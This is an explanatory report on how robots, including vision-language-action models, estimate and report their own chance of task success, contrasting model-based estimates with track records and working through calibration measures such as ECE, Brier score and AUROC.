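# Robots that report their own chance of success, and whether users trust the estimate or the track record

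## What it means for a robot to report its chance of success

A general-purpose home robot tries to carry out requests made in ordinary language. It sometimes fails, and it can warn its owner of that beforehand. If asked to put a vase away on a shelf, the robot could answer "I estimate an 80% chance that I will succeed" or "I succeeded at a similar task 4 times out of 5". Both answers give the same number, but the first is a success estimate, which is a probability the robot computes for this particular request. The second is a track record, which is a count of how the robot's actual attempts turned out.

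The vase example comes from Sheidlower, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Users Understand Robot Foundation Model Performance through Task Success Rates*. They note that if the chance of success is high, the owner can let the robot proceed, and if it is low, the owner may watch closely, teach the robot more, or forbid the attempt. They also wrote sample wordings of the estimate and the track record for another request, moving a bottle of green tea to the refrigerator door. In these, the robot estimates that it will succeed 1 time in 5, yet it has succeeded at a similar task 4 times in 5. Both can be true, because the estimate is for this bottle and this door, while the record is for a different task. An owner who hears both has to decide which to rely on.

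### Policies, attempts and success rates

The program that controls such a robot is called its policy. It is usually a neural network, and it repeatedly turns what the robot observes into the next movement until the attempt ends. A robot foundation model is a general-purpose policy trained on many tasks, so users can ask it to do tasks that nobody has tested. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026) found that every leading company working on the hardest household and industrial tasks now builds on a foundation model. Many of these models are vision-language-action models (VLAs), which take camera images and a written instruction and output movements.

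A rollout is one complete attempt at a task, ending in success or failure, and the task success rate is the share of rollouts that succeed. In September 2026, a humanoid robot from the American company Figure tidied living rooms, folded towels and made beds in 30 homes that were new to it. It succeeded in 237 of 420 attempts, or 56%, according to Леви's column in the newspaper Kommersant, *Подход Figure строится на предварительном обучении*.

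That rate depends on what Figure had agreed to count as a success. According to Infobae's *Crean un robot humanoide que dobla perfecto toallas, hace la cama* (2026), the robot had to finish the whole task, with no credit for partial work. It had to fold a towel within three minutes, leaving the four corners within an inch of each other. Any attempt in which a human intervened for safety counted as a failure. A looser rule could have produced a higher rate from the same 420 attempts, so an 80% success rate may not mean the same thing for two different robots. The owner of the vase would want to know whether putting it on the shelf counts as a success if the robot chips it.

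The size of the record matters too. If the robot succeeds in 4 of 5 attempts at the similar task, the 95% confidence interval for its long-run success rate runs from about 28% to 99%. Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan (2026) note in *FailBench* that even the 20 to 30 real trials evaluators typically use to compare policies are too few to separate them with confidence.

A novel task is one on which nobody has trained or evaluated the policy. Figure's test doesn't quite meet that definition, because the rooms and towels were new but the company had trained the robot on the same three tasks with data from other places. Owners will also ask for fully novel tasks. Rivière and Denain call generalization to new objects and arrangements the key bottleneck for household robots, because a factory can keep its surroundings stable while people at home buy new pans and move the furniture. A robot that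 has only shelved soup cans has no success rate for vases, so it can report either its record for cans or an estimate for vases.

### Before, during and after the attempt

A robot can assess its chances before, during or after a task. *Metrics for Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment and Communication of Proficiency in Human-Robot Teams*, by Norton, Admoni and colleagues, labels these times a priori, in situ and post hoc. Before the task, the robot can only predict. During the task, it can use the assessment to change course or call for help, and afterwards the assessment can inform later attempts.

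Once the attempt is under way, the robot has much more evidence, since it can observe whether the gripper has closed on the vase or missed it. *VLAConf* (Huang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) defines the estimate as the probability that the current attempt will eventually succeed, given the instruction and everything observed so far. An estimate made before acting is the special case in which the robot has made a single observation. *Dynamic Competency Self-Assessment for Autonomous Agents* (Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir, 2023) used a fast statistical test in a simulated delivery task to compare the robot's observations with its own predictions and determine when it should reassess its confidence.

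A camera recording does not always show whether a robot completed its task. Navasardyan and colleagues had 13 vision-language models, which are networks that answer questions about images, judge recordings of 2,197 finished attempts. The best model reached a balanced accuracy of 0.77 (the average of its accuracy on successes and its accuracy on failures), or roughly one wrong verdict in four. None got above 0.60 on assembly tasks where success depended on whether two parts had made contact. If a developer uses such a model to grade thousands of attempts, the robot's track record will include the model's mistakes.

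The owner decides whether to allow the task mainly from the estimate the robot makes before it acts. A warning while the vase is slipping may help someone catch it, but by then the owner has let the robot pick it up. Zollo and Zemel (2025), in *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models*, focus on confidence before the first movement for a similar reason. An average over the whole attempt would often include estimates made after the robot had failed or entered an unsafe state.

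A low estimate need not end in a refusal. Zollo and Zemel describe a robot that holds its gripper above the stem of a wine glass and takes a better look before committing. A robot can also attempt a task under supervision. According to Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*, the company 1X lets owners of its NEO home robot schedule remote supervision by an expert for unfamiliar tasks.

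### When is an estimate a good one?

It takes many attempts to test whether a robot's estimate of 80% was right. If the robot sets a vase down safely once, that success is consistent with 80%, but also with 60% or 99%. The test has two parts, which are easy to confuse.

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. When a calibrated robot reports an 80% chance of success, it succeeds in 80% of those attempts, and the same holds for every other probability it reports. Discrimination is how well the estimates separate successful attempts from failed ones, and a robot can have calibration without discrimination or the reverse.

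Suppose a robot makes 100 attempts. It reports a 90% chance of success for 60 of them, and 45 of those succeed. It reports a 30% chance for the other 40, and 12 of those succeed. The 30% estimate matches the robot's success rate on those attempts, since 12 out of 40 is 30%. The 90% estimate is overconfident, since 45 out of 60 is only 75%.

Expected calibration error, or ECE, is the average gap between stated confidence and actual success rate, with each group weighted by its share of the attempts:

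ECE = 0.6 × |0.90 − 0.75| + 0.4 × |0.30 − 0.30| = 0.09

Real estimates take many values instead of two, so researchers first sort the attempts into bins of similar confidence, which requires many attempts. Zollo and Zemel sorted 500 attempts for each set of tasks into 12 bins. They used only simulation because running enough attempts on physical robots would have been prohibitively expensive.

The Brier score skips the grouping. For each attempt it takes the difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure), squares it, and averages the results, so lower is better:

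Brier = (45 × 0.1² + 15 × 0.9² + 12 × 0.7² + 28 × 0.3²) / 100 = 0.21

More than half of that total comes from the 15 attempts that failed after the robot had given them 90%.

The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that a randomly chosen successful attempt had a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failed one, counting ties as half. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The example has 57 successes and 43 failures, which make 2,451 pairs. The success has the higher estimate in 1,260 pairs and the two tie in 1,011, so the AUROC is about 0.72. *RoboJev* (Chen, 2026) reports an AUROC of 0.993 for a model that judges finished attempts by one type of robot, and 0.890 on attempts from laboratories and robots new to the model. Judging a finished attempt is much easier than predicting its outcome.

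If the robot instead gave every attempt a 57% chance of success, its ECE would be 0, because 57 of the 100 attempts succeed. Its Brier score would be worse, at 0.245, and the owner couldn't use its estimates to predict which attempts will fail. The table also includes a corrected version of the original robot, which reports 75% wherever the original reported 90%. The last column shows the results for an owner who allows every attempt with an estimate above 50%.

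| Estimates given | ECE | Brier score | AUROC | Failures among allowed attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% or 30% | 0.09 | 0.210 | 0.72 | 15 of 60 |
| 75% or 30% | 0 | 0.197 | 0.72 | 15 of 60 |
| Always 57% | 0 | 0.245 | 0.50 | 43 of 100 |

Francis-Meretzki, Mutti and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Difference Calibration in Sequential Tasks*, explain the pattern by splitting the Brier score into the squared calibration gap and the uncertainty left over among attempts that received the same estimate. This uncertainty is largest when half of those attempts succeed. The two parts are 0.0135 and 0.1965 for the original robot, and 0 and 0.245 for the robot that always gives 57%. Anyone with a list of past outcomes can remove the original robot's first part completely by correcting its 90% estimates to 75%. No such correction can improve the constant robot's score, because that robot gives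 every attempt the same estimate.

A robot that quotes its overall success rate before every attempt is the constant robot. Even if the rate is accurate, it is the same for a vase in the open and a vase wedged behind a lamp. Huang and colleagues tested a forecaster of this kind. Its ECE was lower than their learned estimator's (0.017 against 0.062), but its AUROC was exactly 0.5, against 0.876 for the estimator. Separate records for each task are more useful, since the owner can at least see that the robot is worse with towels than with cups.

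How much miscalibration hurts depends on what is at stake and on where the stated and true chances of success fall relative to the owner's threshold. For an owner who thinks a broken vase is four times as bad as a shelved vase is good, letting the robot try is worthwhile only if its chance of success is above 80%. If the robot states 90% but its true chance is 75%, this owner will let it try when they shouldn't. An owner with a threshold of 50% would lose nothing by the same error, because both numbers are above the threshold.

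### Three ways to answer the request

One position is to ask the robot, since it has access to information its owner lacks, such as the camera image as its policy processes it and the policy's inner state. *A Factor-Based Framework for Decision-Making Competency Self-Assessment*, a 2022 paper on what it calls machine self-confidence, argues that people could trust a robot to assess its own limits, provided the measure truly reflects how well the robot's models, data and algorithms fit the task. The argument depends on this condition. For example, a VLA may put a high probability on its next movement, but Godwin (2026) points out in *CalVLA* that this value shows only that the probabilities are concentrated and is not a known probability of success. A robot can keep issuing confident movements after it has missed its grasp.

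Another position is to base the estimate on real attempts. This avoids the question of whether the robot can introspect, because the vase, or a similar object, either reached the shelf or did not. The difficulty is then deciding what counts as similar. Norton and colleagues allow past performance on the same or similar tasks as an assessment before acting, assuming the robot can work out how that performance relates to the present task and its context. For a novel task, working out that relation is the whole difficulty.

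The newest proposal is to simulate the attempt first. Developers train a world model, a network that predicts what the cameras will show after each movement, then start it from a real image and let the robot's policy act inside the prediction. The success rate across many simulated attempts becomes the estimate. Jeon and Ye (2026), in *RoboWorld*, found a correlation of 0.989 between scores obtained this way and real evaluations. However, a high correlation does not establish calibration, because a simulator that added 20 percentage points to every success rate would still correlate perfectly with reality. World models can inflate success rates by rendering a missed grasp as a successful lift, as *ProWorld* (2026) describes.

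These positions overlap, since a learned estimator needs recorded outcomes to calibrate it and a simulator needs real attempts to check it against. They differ in how they use past attempts to predict a new one, so their accuracy differs most on novel tasks, where owners also most need the estimate. Francis-Meretzki and colleagues cite success rates of 30% to 60% for VLAs on tasks outside their training. At those rates, the average alone is a poor guide to whether the next attempt will succeed.

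Two further disagreements are about what information users value and what information improves their decisions, which may not be the same. In the 2026 user study by Sheidlower and colleagues, users wanted both real data and estimates. Researchers distinguish the trust that people report from reliance, which is whether they let the robot act, watch it, or take over. *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* (2024) discusses experiments in which robots reported their self-confidence to human supervisors. It considers a small rise in trust a better sign than a large one would have been, because the robot faced a difficult delivery task. An owner who trusts the robot more after hearing an estimate benefits only if they still carry the vase themselves when the robot would have dropped it.

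## The case for the robot's own estimate, computed from a model of the task

The main argument for the robot's own estimate is that it concerns the task and scene at hand. If a robot has only ever shelved vases from a clear table, its owner has to guess how it will do when the vase stands behind a lamp. A robot with a model of the task can add the lamp and recalculate its chance of success.

*A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* adds that people are poorly equipped to estimate a robot's chance of success themselves. Someone who watches a colleague do one job can usually judge what else that colleague could do. Judging a robot this way misleads its owner, because robots fail in ways that people don't.

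*A Factor-Based Framework for Decision-Making Competency Self-Assessment* points to the Kalman filter as a precedent for a machine that estimates its own error. The filter is an algorithm that estimates quantities such as position from noisy sensors and computes how large the error in each estimate is likely to be. Engineers can compare these predicted errors with the real ones, and in a correctly tuned filter the two agree. Supporters of self-assessment want robots to do the same for whole tasks. If a robot reliably reported when its chance of success was poor, its owner would know when to carry the vase themselves.

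### Five sources of confidence

The methods in this section need a model that the robot can run forward. A common form, the Markov decision process, lists the possible states of the world, the actions available in each state, the probability that an action leads from one state to another, and a reward for each step. For the vase, a state would include the positions of the gripper, the vase and the lamp, and one probability would be the chance that closing the gripper leaves the vase securely held. A planning algorithm, or solver, then searches for the policy that earns the highest average reward.

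Factorized Machine Self-Confidence (FaMSeC) is a framework that uses such a model to report on the robot's competence. Its developers illustrate it with a self-driving truck that must deliver doughnuts across a road network while a motorcycle gang tries to intercept it. A human dispatcher decides beforehand whether to send the truck. FaMSeC splits the truck's confidence into five factors, which this report explains using the vase example instead.

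| Factor | What it measures | A reason for low confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Command interpretation | Whether the robot's formal goal matches what the user meant | "Put it away" could mean the shelf or the cupboard |
| Model validity | Whether the model's predictions match reality | The vase is heavier than the model assumes |
| Solver quality | Whether the plan is close to the best a stronger planner would find | The planner ran out of time to find a path around the lamp |
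| Outcome assessment | Whether the plan is likely to produce acceptable results | Even the best path passes close to the lamp |
| Past performance | What earlier attempts at the same or similar tasks add | The robot dropped two vases last week |

*A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* gives complete calculations only for outcome assessment and solver quality. For the other factors, it offers possible approaches and explains why they are harder. A robot's plan and its simulated results are easy to measure, but it is hard to measure how well a reward function matches what someone meant by "put it away".

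### From simulated rewards to a single score

Outcome assessment compares the whole range of results with a standard set by someone other than the robot. The planner already computes an average reward, which the robot could report, but an average doesn't show how often things go badly. Its units are also arbitrary, since doubling every reward would double the average without changing what the robot does.

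The robot first simulates its plan many times and records the total reward z from each run. The user or an evaluator chooses a threshold z*, the lowest total they would accept. The robot then computes two averages over all the runs:

U = average of max(z − z*, 0)

L = average of max(z* − z, 0)

U measures by how much the plan beats the threshold, counting the runs that fall short as zero, and L measures by how much it falls short, counting the runs that beat the threshold as zero. The score combines them:

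Outcome assessment = (U − L) / (U + L)

The score ranges from −1, when no run beats the threshold, to 1, when no run falls short. (The full formula raises U and L to a power k, which adjusts the score's sensitivity around zero; here k is 1.) In one of the developers' examples, half the runs end 25 points above the threshold and half end 5 points below it. U is 12.5 and L is 2.5, so the score is 10/15, or about 0.67.

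An owner who considers a broken vase four times as bad as a shelved vase is good could give success 10 points and breakage −40, with the threshold at 0. If the vase reaches the shelf in 90 of 100 simulated attempts, U is 9, L is 4 and the score is 0.38. With 80 successes, both averages are 8 and the score is 0. With 50, the score is −0.6. The score changes sign at a success rate of 80%, where this owner should switch from allowing the attempt to refusing it.

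The score therefore reflects the stakes as well as the chance of success, so it is not a probability. For an owner who finds a breakage only as bad as a success is good, the same 80 successes would give U = 8 and L = 2, for a score of 0.6. Including the stakes is an advantage over a plain success estimate, but nobody can check a score of 0.38 by counting successes. Where only success or failure matters, developers can use a simpler version, which divides the share of runs above the threshold by the share below it. A ratio of 4 means an 80% chance of success, which researchers can test against real outcomes with the Brier score.

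A dispatcher may not want either number. In an experiment with human supervisors, the researchers converted the scores into points on a verbal rating scale. A later section covers the results.

In the truck example, the score also depended on the road map. The developers ran 1,000 simulations on each of three maps, using the same rewards and planning method. On the hardest map, the gang always caught the truck, and the score was −1. The score was higher on a map with a few ways to escape, and highest on one with several routes to the destination.

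But plans with very different risks can get the same score. Suppose one plan has a 99% chance of gaining 1 point and a 1% chance of losing 33, while another has equal chances of gaining 3 points and losing 1. Both score 0.5. The owner of an heirloom vase would want to know which risk they were accepting. The developers acknowledge the problem and suggest remedies, such as scoring the plan against several thresholds.

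Solver quality accounts for a robot that has a good model but too little time to plan with it. The robot compares the rewards its planner earns with those expected from a slower, trusted planner. A score of 1 means the two planners are equally good, and 0 means the robot's planner is much worse. Since the robot can't run the trusted planner on every new task, the developers trained neural networks on 341 random road networks to predict its results. This factor is needed because looking fewer steps ahead hurts performance more on some maps than on others. On a map with 13 intersections, planners that looked 6 to 10 steps ahead did about equally well. On a map with 45, a planner that looked 10 steps ahead did far worse than one that looked 25 steps ahead.

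### Multiplying the chances of single actions

A robot that has never shelved a vase may still have driven to tables, picked up glasses and placed cans on shelves. Frasca and Scheutz (2022), in *A Framework for Robot Self-Assessment of Expected Task Performance*, use a robot's record on such actions to estimate its chance of completing a plan it has never carried out. For each action, the robot counts how often it achieved the intended effect when the preconditions held. The preconditions for picking up a caddy are that the gripper is empty and the caddy is within reach, and the intended effect is that the robot is holding the caddy.

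If every action in the plan has to succeed, the chance of completing the plan is the product of the chances of its actions. Suppose the robot has these success rates:

- drive to the table: 99%
- locate the vase: 95%
- grasp it: 84%
- drive to the shelf: 98%
- set it down: 90%

0.99 × 0.95 × 0.84 × 0.98 × 0.90 ≈ 0.70

The robot would report a 70% chance of success, even though each action succeeds at least 84% of the time. The calculation also shows that the grasp is the step most likely to fail, so an owner could help by handing the robot the vase.

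Frasca and Scheutz simulate the plan step by step instead of just multiplying the steps' chances of success, because an early failure may not matter until later, or at all. If the caddy slips from the gripper, the robot can still drive to the next table, and the plan fails only when the robot tries to put down a caddy it isn't holding. If the arm doesn't end up raised as intended, the plan may still succeed. The simulation also gives an expected duration.

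Keeping only the relevant preconditions helps a robot estimate its chance of success in unfamiliar scenes. Its estimate for fetching a large gear stays the same if someone removes all the small gears, because no step in the plan depends on them. A model that treated every arrangement of the room as a separate state would have to learn the new arrangement from scratch.

Frasca and Scheutz tested the method on a wheeled robot with an arm, which had to collect machine parts from tables around a small arena. The robot practised by trying to fetch each part 25 times and to assemble a full caddy 25 times. They compared 15 simulated attempts with 15 real ones for each of two tasks. They judged the predicted success rate accurate for fetching a large gear, and the robot correctly predicted that picking up the gear was the step most likely to fail. Assembling a whole caddy was harder to predict. The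 real robot sometimes failed to deliver the finished caddy because its motion planner could not find a path for the arm, which the simulations had not predicted. The predicted completion time was also much less accurate for assembling the caddy than for fetching the gear.

However, fifteen real attempts are a weak test. If 12 succeeded, any estimate between 52% and 96% would have been consistent with the result.

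The multiplication also assumes that an action's chance of success depends only on the preconditions the robot tracks. Suppose the robot always grasps and places correctly in good light, succeeds at each only half the time in dim light, and has worked equally often in both. Its overall success rate for each action is 75%, so it estimates a 56% chance of completing both. The real chance is 100% in good light and 25% in dim light. The robot's estimate would be wrong in either light until someone added lighting to the preconditions.

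### Checking the designers' assumptions

Every robot program makes assumptions about its surroundings and hardware, and it tends to fail when they don't hold, as in the lighting problem. Assumption-alignment tracking tests these assumptions. In *Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment Using Assumption-Alignment Tracking*, Cao, Gautam and colleagues had designers list them and write a small program, called a checker, for each one they could test. For a robot arm arranging nine coloured blocks on a table, the checkers tested whether the image was as bright as expected, whether all the blocks were visible and whether the gripper worked. A few others measured progress, such as the share of blocks already moved.

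The results of all the checkers at a given moment form a list of numbers. The robot searches its past runs for the moments with the most similar lists. Each of these gives a ratio between the time the robot actually needed from that point on and the time its plan had allowed. The robot applies the ratios to its current plan:

predicted total time = time elapsed + planned time remaining × ratio

The arm had 300 seconds to finish and needed about 9 seconds per move under normal conditions. Suppose 30 seconds have passed and 12 moves remain, which should take 108 seconds. If the remaining work took 1.1, 1.5, 2, 3 and 4 times as long as planned in the five most similar past moments, the predicted totals are 149, 192, 246, 354 and 462 seconds. Three of the five are within the limit, so the estimated chance of success is 60%. The actual method gives more weight to the most similar moments.

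Cao and colleagues tried this on a simulated robot driving to its charger, a simulated robot in a grid maze, and the real arm with its blocks. In the driving task, the rate of detected violations correlated strongly with the time the robot needed (0.78 to 0.89 across four layouts). In all three studies, the method separated successes from failures well by halfway through the allotted time. It did so much earlier for driving and for the blocks, where an overhead camera showed the whole scene at once. The maze robot could sense only its immediate surroundings, so it had to move around to discover that its map was wrong.

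An owner deciding whether to allow a task benefits most from early warnings, and the assumption checkers were better at giving them than the progress checkers. A robot can detect a noisy camera image almost at once, but it can detect a delay only after the task has been running for a while.

Cao, Crandall and Goodrich, in *Improving Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment via Meta-Assessment*, report that the probabilities had an AUROC of 0.916 and an expected calibration error of 9.2% for the driving task, and 0.774 and 24.4% for the real arm. A standard correction fitted to further recorded outcomes reduced the arm's calibration error to 1.8% but did not change its AUROC. These figures cover moments throughout the attempts, including late ones, so they probably overstate how well the robot could have predicted the outcome before it moved.

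The method also takes extra work to implement. For the driving robot, the task program was about 1,100 lines of code, and the self-assessment was more than 2,700. Limiting the checks to the robot's sensors preserved most of the accuracy in that study, but someone still had to understand the software well enough to list its assumptions.

### When the model is missing or wrong

Most of the robots that owners might soon ask to shelve a vase run on learned policies, which rarely come with an explicit model of the task. A vision-language-action model, for example, has no list of preconditions, no table of action probabilities and no written assumptions for a checker to test. Frasca and Scheutz argue that their method could work with a learned policy if the robot also learned an explicit model of how its actions change the world, but they warn that the estimates would be inaccurate for situations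 the robot had seldom encountered. *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* also acknowledges that full predictions of a task's outcome are much harder to obtain without a model, and that its scores don't account for errors in the robot's perception. A learned video simulator could supply the missing model, though it would add errors of its own.

A robot with a model has a different problem, which is that the model may be wrong. Suppose the model gives the gripper a 95% chance of holding a glazed vase, but the real figure is 60%. Ten thousand simulated grasps will produce an estimate very close to 95%. Running more simulations will reduce the random error in the estimate, but it won't correct the error in the model. The robot will then report a high chance of success, and nothing in its calculation will indicate that the figure is too high.

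FaMSeC's developers compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people with little skill overrate themselves because they lack the knowledge to see their mistakes. They address it with the model validity factor, for which the robot records what happened in its real attempts and computes how probable those events would be if the model were right. Suppose the model gives each grasp a 95% chance of holding the vase, but the vase stayed in the gripper in only 12 of 20 real grasps. If the model were right, the chance of a result that bad would be about 3 in a million. The robot should then report low confidence in its model, and the owner should disregard the outcome score, however high it is.

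The factors are meant to check one another. In one simulation on the easiest road map, the truck's planner stopped before finding a good route, and outcome assessment came out at −1. The prediction was correct for that plan, but a dispatcher who saw only this score would have concluded that the map was impossible. The solver quality score would have shown that the problem was the planner. Both scores rely on the same model, however, so they are only as trustworthy as that model.

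This is a good reply for a robot that has already worked in similar conditions, but a much weaker one for a novel task, because the test needs a log of real attempts. The developers say that a truck entering a new road network has no such log. They suggest instead checking in advance that the model has certain desirable properties, such as a way to reach the goal with some minimum probability. A model can pass that check and still be wrong about glazed vases. The developers also accept that a robot can at best "detect whatever it is designed to look for".

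Cao and colleagues ran two tests outside the robot's range of experience. In one, they damaged a simulated robot's steering more severely than in any training run, so that it drove in circles. The checkers detected the violations immediately, but the robot kept predicting success for a long time because none of its past cases resembled this one. In the other, a person moved each block away just before a real arm could grasp it. The assumption checkers missed this, partly because one was faulty, and the estimate based on them alone predicted success throughout. The progress checkers lowered the estimate after 30 to 40 seconds because the arm was making no progress.

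### Past attempts inside the estimate

These methods use much of the same evidence as a track record. The action probabilities that Frasca and Scheutz multiply are track records for single actions. Assumption-alignment tracking computes its probability from the outcomes of earlier runs, and it needs more of those outcomes to correct its calibration. FaMSeC needs a log to test its model, and past performance is one of its five factors.

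FaMSeC's developers include that factor because experience can reveal what the model leaves out. If fuel prices rise, the gang might stop chasing trucks and wait in ambush at the junctions that are hardest to escape. The truck's model contains nothing about fuel, but the truck could learn of the ambushes from its own deliveries or from another company's. The developers suggest that past performance could then override the scores computed from the model. They also propose that the factor start low when the robot first attempts a task, even if it has understood the request perfectly.

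The methods differ mainly in what they count. A track record counts whole tasks, Frasca and Scheutz count actions, and assumption-alignment tracking counts moments when conditions were similar. A robot could therefore have moved bottles successfully 4 times in 5 and still give itself a 1 in 5 chance of putting green tea in the refrigerator door. Its record might come from wide, open shelves, while its estimate includes many failures to place things in narrow spaces. In that case the owner would do better to believe the estimate, because it draws on the more relevant part of the robot's past.

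An estimate built from past attempts is also imprecise when there are few of them. Suppose the 84% for grasping the vase came from 21 successes in 25 tries. The 95% confidence interval for that rate runs from 64% to 95%, so with the rates for the other four actions held fixed, the chance of shelving the vase ranges from 53% to 79%. An owner who hears only "70%" can't tell whether the robot has tried that grasp 25 times or 2,500.

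## The case for the robot's own estimate, read from a learned policy

Even without an explicit model of its task, a VLA computes many numbers each time it chooses a movement. Several research groups have tried to turn these numbers into the kind of internal estimate that Sheidlower and colleagues asked users about.

### The probability of the next movement

Many VLAs choose movements much as a language model chooses words. OpenVLA, an open-source model, describes each movement with seven numbers: three for moving the gripper, three for rotating it, and one for opening or closing it. It divides each number's range into 256 bins, gives every bin a probability, and picks the most probable one. Researchers call each pick an action token.

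Zollo and Zemel average the probabilities of the chosen tokens:

confidence = (p₁ + p₂ + … + p_D) / D

Here D is the number of tokens and each p is the probability of one chosen token. The estimate is calculated before the first movement, when the policy has only the instruction and its first view of the scene. If the seven probabilities for reaching towards the vase are 0.95, 0.90, 0.85, 0.60, 0.90, 0.80 and 0.95, the robot reports their average, 85%.

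The shelf doesn't appear in that calculation. The policy learned its probabilities by imitating demonstrated movements, and it was never trained to predict whether an attempt would succeed. The 85% is the average of the seven numbers, while the probability of the whole movement is their product, or about 30%. Zollo and Zemel use the average because a policy tends to assign high probabilities in situations that resemble its training, where it also tends to succeed. They treat this link as a hypothesis to test.

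They also explain why they didn't borrow two methods from language model research. One is to ask the model how confident it is, but current VLAs can't be expected to answer questions about themselves. The other is to compare many answers to the same question, but a robot can't shelve the same vase ten times to see whether the results agree.

The test used four VLAs (OpenVLA, MolmoAct, UniVLA and NORA) in LIBERO, a simulator in which a robot arm handles bowls, bottles and groceries. LIBERO groups its tasks into suites of ten. The Spatial, Object and Goal suites each vary one thing, while LIBERO-10 has longer tasks, such as putting both the soup and the tomato sauce in a basket. Each model attempted each task from 50 starting arrangements, for 500 attempts per suite. Two compressed versions of OpenVLA also ran on three of the suites, bringing the total to 22 combinations of model and suite.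 All the models had trained on LIBERO tasks, so the test did not include new tasks.

The table shows two suites for each model. Its last column gives the Brier score a robot would get if it always reported its true success rate p for the suite. That score is p × (1 − p).

| Model and suite | Success rate | ECE | Brier score | Brier score if always reporting the success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
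| OpenVLA, Object | 88.0% | 0.060 | 0.108 | 0.106 |
| OpenVLA, LIBERO-10 | 53.2% | 0.381 | 0.398 | 0.249 |
| MolmoAct, Object | 93.6% | 0.046 | 0.062 | 0.060 |
| MolmoAct, LIBERO-10 | 77.2% | 0.175 | 0.205 | 0.176 |
| UniVLA, Spatial | 97.2% | 0.162 | 0.064 | 0.027 |
| UniVLA, LIBERO-10 | 93.2% | 0.134 | 0.092 | 0.063 |
| NORA, Object | 96.0% | 0.210 | 0.090 | 0.038 |
| NORA, Goal | 88.0% | 0.065 | 0.111 | 0.106 |

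OpenVLA and MolmoAct tended to be better calibrated on the task suites where they succeeded more often, so an owner gets the worst estimates for the tasks that most need watching. On LIBERO-10, OpenVLA failed nearly half the time, and its estimates were off by 38 percentage points on average.

UniVLA and NORA showed no such clear pattern. UniVLA succeeded 97.2% of the time on the Spatial suite, which left almost no room for overconfidence, and its estimates there were mostly too low. Zollo and Zemel suggest that token design may matter. In OpenVLA and MolmoAct, each token stands for a movement along one dimension. UniVLA and NORA output compressed codes that another part of the system decodes into movements, so a code's probability may be less closely related to success.

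The robot that always reports its success rate has the better Brier score in every row of the table and in the 14 combinations that the table omits. The comparison unfairly favors it, because its rate is calculated from the outcomes of the attempts, while the token average uses no outcomes. Still, the result is discouraging for anyone who hoped to use the raw number, because any information the first-step confidence gave about individual attempts did not make up for its poor calibration.

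### Rewording the request and correcting the score

A policy's confidence can change when its owner says "grab the mug" instead of "pick up the coffee cup", although the task is the same. Zollo and Zemel therefore had a language model write 20 rephrasings of each instruction and averaged the policy's confidence across them. The robot still acted on the original wording.

For OpenVLA, this cut the ECE by up to about 40%, from 0.088 to 0.053 on the Spatial suite, from 0.060 to 0.036 on Object and from 0.151 to 0.116 on Goal. The researchers tested the other three models only on Spatial, where ECE changed little and MolmoAct's rose slightly. Brier scores improved much less than ECE. OpenVLA's Brier score on Spatial fell from 0.150 to 0.145, so the estimates matched the overall success rate better without becoming much better at identifying which attempts would fail.

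The averaged number also includes confidence in movements that the robot won't make. OpenVLA's first movement under a rephrased instruction exactly matched its first movement under the original in only 10% to 43% of cases, depending on the suite, though most of the differences were small. These figures exclude the gripper, which almost always matched.

The second remedy uses recorded outcomes. Platt scaling is a standard way to convert a score into a probability, and it passes the score c through an S-shaped curve:

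probability = 1 / (1 + e^−(αc + β))

The value of α sets how steep the curve is, and β shifts it towards higher or lower probabilities. A developer collects attempts with known outcomes and chooses the α and β that make those outcomes most probable. For example, with α = 10 and β = −8, a score of 0.9 becomes a 73% chance of success, 0.8 becomes 50%, and 0.7 becomes 27%. As long as α is positive, the attempt with the higher score still has the higher probability, so the AUROC stays the same.

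Zollo and Zemel found that a single curve was too crude for all seven dimensions of the robot's action. The gripper opens or closes in nearly every demonstration, whereas a large turn of the wrist may be rare, and one dimension's ECE could be twice another's. They fitted a separate curve to each dimension and averaged the seven corrected values. In tests on OpenVLA and MolmoAct, this consistently beat a single curve and lowered the ECE by almost 20% in some cases. They fitted the curves on a fifth of the attempts in each suite, or about 100. A home robot would need a similar number of attempts with known outcomes to make the same correction.

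### Certainty after the vase has fallen

The robot's estimate may improve if it can safely start moving before it commits to the task. Zollo and Zemel tracked OpenVLA's confidence throughout its attempts and found that calibration improved sharply until about halfway, then levelled off or got worse again. The gap in confidence between successful and failed attempts also tended to be widest around the halfway point.

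The researchers illustrate the possible benefit with a robot placing a wine bottle on a rack. In one attempt, its confidence dropped sharply between 20% and 40% of the way through, and it later knocked the bottle over. In another, its confidence started low but recovered, and the bottle reached the rack. A rule that stopped the robot only when its confidence was unusually low and its gripper was near an object would have stopped the first attempt and allowed the second, but it would also have interrupted at least one other attempt that succeeded. The rule also relied on knowing how far through the attempt the robot was, which the researchers could calculate only after the attempt had ended.

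The late decline points to the main objection to these estimates, which is that a policy can be certain about its next movement even when the task is going to fail. Once the vase has smashed on the floor, its chance of reaching the shelf is zero, but the policy may still give a high probability to lifting the robot's arm towards the shelf, because that movement usually comes next.

Uncertainty can be just as misleading. Francis-Meretzki and colleagues give the example of a policy trained on demonstrations in which people opened and closed the gripper at random while moving the arm without an object. The policy's uncertainty about whether to open or close the empty gripper will be high, but the choice doesn't affect whether the task succeeds.

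In *Shifting Uncertainty to Critical Moments*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) averaged entropy, which is high when a policy spreads its probability over many bins, over all of OpenVLA's movements in an attempt. This average separated failures from successes well on the Spatial suite, with an AUROC of 0.845, but did slightly worse than chance on LIBERO-10, with an AUROC of 0.468.

Their explanation is that many failures involve only a brief spell of uncertainty, which averaging over a long attempt hides. For example, a 300-step attempt might have an entropy of 0.5, except for 15 steps at 3.0 while the vase is slipping. The average is 0.625, so this failed attempt looks safer than a successful one that stays at 0.65. If the robot instead averages over every run of 50 consecutive steps and keeps the highest result, the failed attempt scores 1.25 and the successful one still scores 0.65.

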